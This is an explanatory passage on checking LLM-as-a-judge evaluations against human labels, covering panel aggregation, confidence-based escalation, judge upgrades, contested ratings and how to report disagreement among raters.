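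With panels of 11 to 20 small judges, one of the two versions gave the best results on 11 of 12 datasets. The largest improvement over a majority vote was a 26.8% cut in error, on ratings from UltraFeedback, but the cut was only 9% compared with a simple average of the scores, which is the more natural alternative for ratings. An evaluator without labels also couldn't have known which version to use. On one set of human preferences, the second version was right 69.5% of the time, the majority vote 62.6%, and the first version 54.3%, but on two other sets the first version did better than the second.

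The main assumption fails in the wing example. If every judge learned the schoolbook account, that belief may be the strongest thing they share, and *CARE* would treat it as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful, so the evaluator still needs human labels in those cases.

Afrin and Shihab compared *CARE* with a plain average on a harder task, picking the best of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems with a panel of five. *CARE* picked a correct answer for 9.2% of the problems and the plain average for 10.0%. None of the other ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the average either. But the model that wrote the answers was so weak that most problems had no correct answer among the 32, so the test could have missed a real advantage.

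### Passing doubtful items to people

Labels can also show which verdicts a judge can give without help. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) start with a cheap judge and pass a comparison to a stronger one only if the cheap judge's confidence falls below a threshold. If even the strongest judge's confidence is too low, the system gives no verdict. To measure confidence, they prompt each judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and average the probabilities it gives. Confidence is low when the judge's answer changes depending on whose examples it sees.

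The method sets its thresholds using about 500 comparisons that people have judged. It starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it as long as the judge's disagreement with people stays, with high confidence, below a chosen maximum. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of comparisons. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave a verdict on 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of those verdicts.

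This is safer than trusting a panel whenever it is unanimous, because the human labels also reveal verdicts that are confident and wrong. But the guarantee covers only average agreement with people across all comparisons that receive a verdict. The system could reach 85% agreement while most of its remaining errors favoured one model.

The evaluator still has to deal with the 37% of comparisons that have no verdict. Dorner and colleagues point out that leaving them out can bias the result if a judge is unsure about one model's answers more often than another's. People can judge those comparisons but will find them difficult too. Jung and colleagues collected several human verdicts on each comparison and found that an average of 81.5% of people sided with the majority where the system had given no verdict, compared with 90.2% where it had.

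### When the judge is replaced

Thresholds and error rates apply to only one version of a judge. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. The judge in the first example, which passes 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, gives the model a score of 64%. A better judge that still passes 90% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones gives it 58%, so the model seems to have become worse although only the judge has changed.

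In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang tested how upgrading a judge affects its accuracy. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, four successive releases of MiniMax's M2, and two other models for reference. The table shows how often the judges matched the gold labels.

| Test set | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, built to mislead judges | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
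| PandaLM, general instructions | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical questions | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A model almost twenty times the size was much better on one set, somewhat better on another and no better on the other two. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a statistically reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen model to the next one up. None of the MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before. The technical set had only 200 items, so the study could have missed modest gains there.

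The software around a judge can also change the scores. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. But their program recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't save the raw outputs, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. They recommend publishing the number of unreadable verdicts and the rule for handling them along with the scores.

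An evaluator who replaces a judge should have the old and new judges grade the same stored answers, and measure the new judge's error rates before comparing its scores with earlier ones. People don't have to label those answers again, because their labels don't depend on the judge.

### When informed people disagree

All these corrections move a judge's score towards the human labels, so they are only as meaningful as the labels. The physics in the two wing drafts has a right answer, and a majority who believed the schoolbook account would still be wrong. But if two experienced teachers were asked whether a twelve-year-old would follow a draft, they could understand the question in the same way and give different answers. A majority label on that question records which answer more teachers chose, and there may be no further fact that would make the label right or wrong. The same doubt applies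 to ChaosNLI's contested items.

Some disagreements disappear once the question is clearer. For example, reviewers may disagree about a formal statement that corrects an error in the textbook it came from, until someone decides whether the statement has to match the printed text or what the author intended.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study *rating indeterminacy*, where an item has more than one reasonable rating. They argue that the usual labelling form hides it, because raters have to choose one option even when they find two acceptable. Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. For 20 of them, only "yes" is reasonable, for 30 only "no", and 50 could defend either answer. If 40 of those 50 choose "no", the count is 30 "yes" to 70 "no". The gold label becomes "not toxic", although 70 of the 100 people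 consider "toxic" a reasonable answer.

The form can then penalize a good judge. A judge that finds both answers reasonable but chooses "yes" when in doubt would be marked wrong on this comment, even though half the raters share its view, while a judge that finds the comment clearly harmless would be marked right, even though most people would accept "yes".

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge ranked best by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for several reasonable answers. They recommend asking raters to mark every option they find reasonable, called a *response set*. They also warn that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness as the labels it relies on. If making raters choose a single answer has distorted the labels, collecting more of them only gives a more precise estimate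 of the wrong quantity.

### Can a judge stand in for a person?

When no single answer is right, an evaluator can still check whether a judge behaves like another human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, using a modest number of labelled examples. Across ten datasets and six models, models sometimes passed the test, and the prompt affected how well they did.

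That test was designed for projects in which the same people label every item, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with several human labels for each, and measures how well the labels agree. It then replaces one human label per item with the judge's and measures agreement again. The judge passes if agreement is not meaningfully lower. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real cases tested, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

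Passing the test shows that the judge preserves whatever the human annotators have in common, including their mistakes. If most of the annotators believe the incorrect schoolbook explanation of lift, a judge that applies the correct physics will agree with them less than one that repeats the mistake, and it may fail. The test therefore suits questions of taste or interpretation better than questions of fact. The result also applies only to the kind of people who supplied the labels. A judge that can replace a physics teacher in rating a draft's clarity might be a poor substitute for a twelve-year-old.

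### What to report instead of one verdict

When people disagree on a question, a judge's score can still predict how a particular group would answer under particular instructions. A publisher can use that prediction as long as the report names the group and gives the spread of its answers. A label of just "clear" or "unclear" would hide the difference between a draft that nearly all teachers accept and one they disagree about.

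Questions with a right answer need separate treatment, because averaging them with contested ones produces a number that is neither an accuracy nor a forecast. For P's draft, with invented figures, the report could look like this:

A sample report on one draft could include a physicist's finding that the physics is wrong, because the two streams of air don't have to meet again. Whether a twelve-year-old would follow the draft is a separate question, on which teachers disagreed. Of 20 teachers, 9 found only "yes" reasonable, 4 found only "no" reasonable, and 7 could defend either answer. The judge forecast that 75% of teachers would find "yes" reasonable, and the actual figure was 80%. On 100 other drafts, its forecast missed by 12 percentage points on average. The report would also list the judge's model and version, the exact prompt, the date, and the number of unreadable answers.
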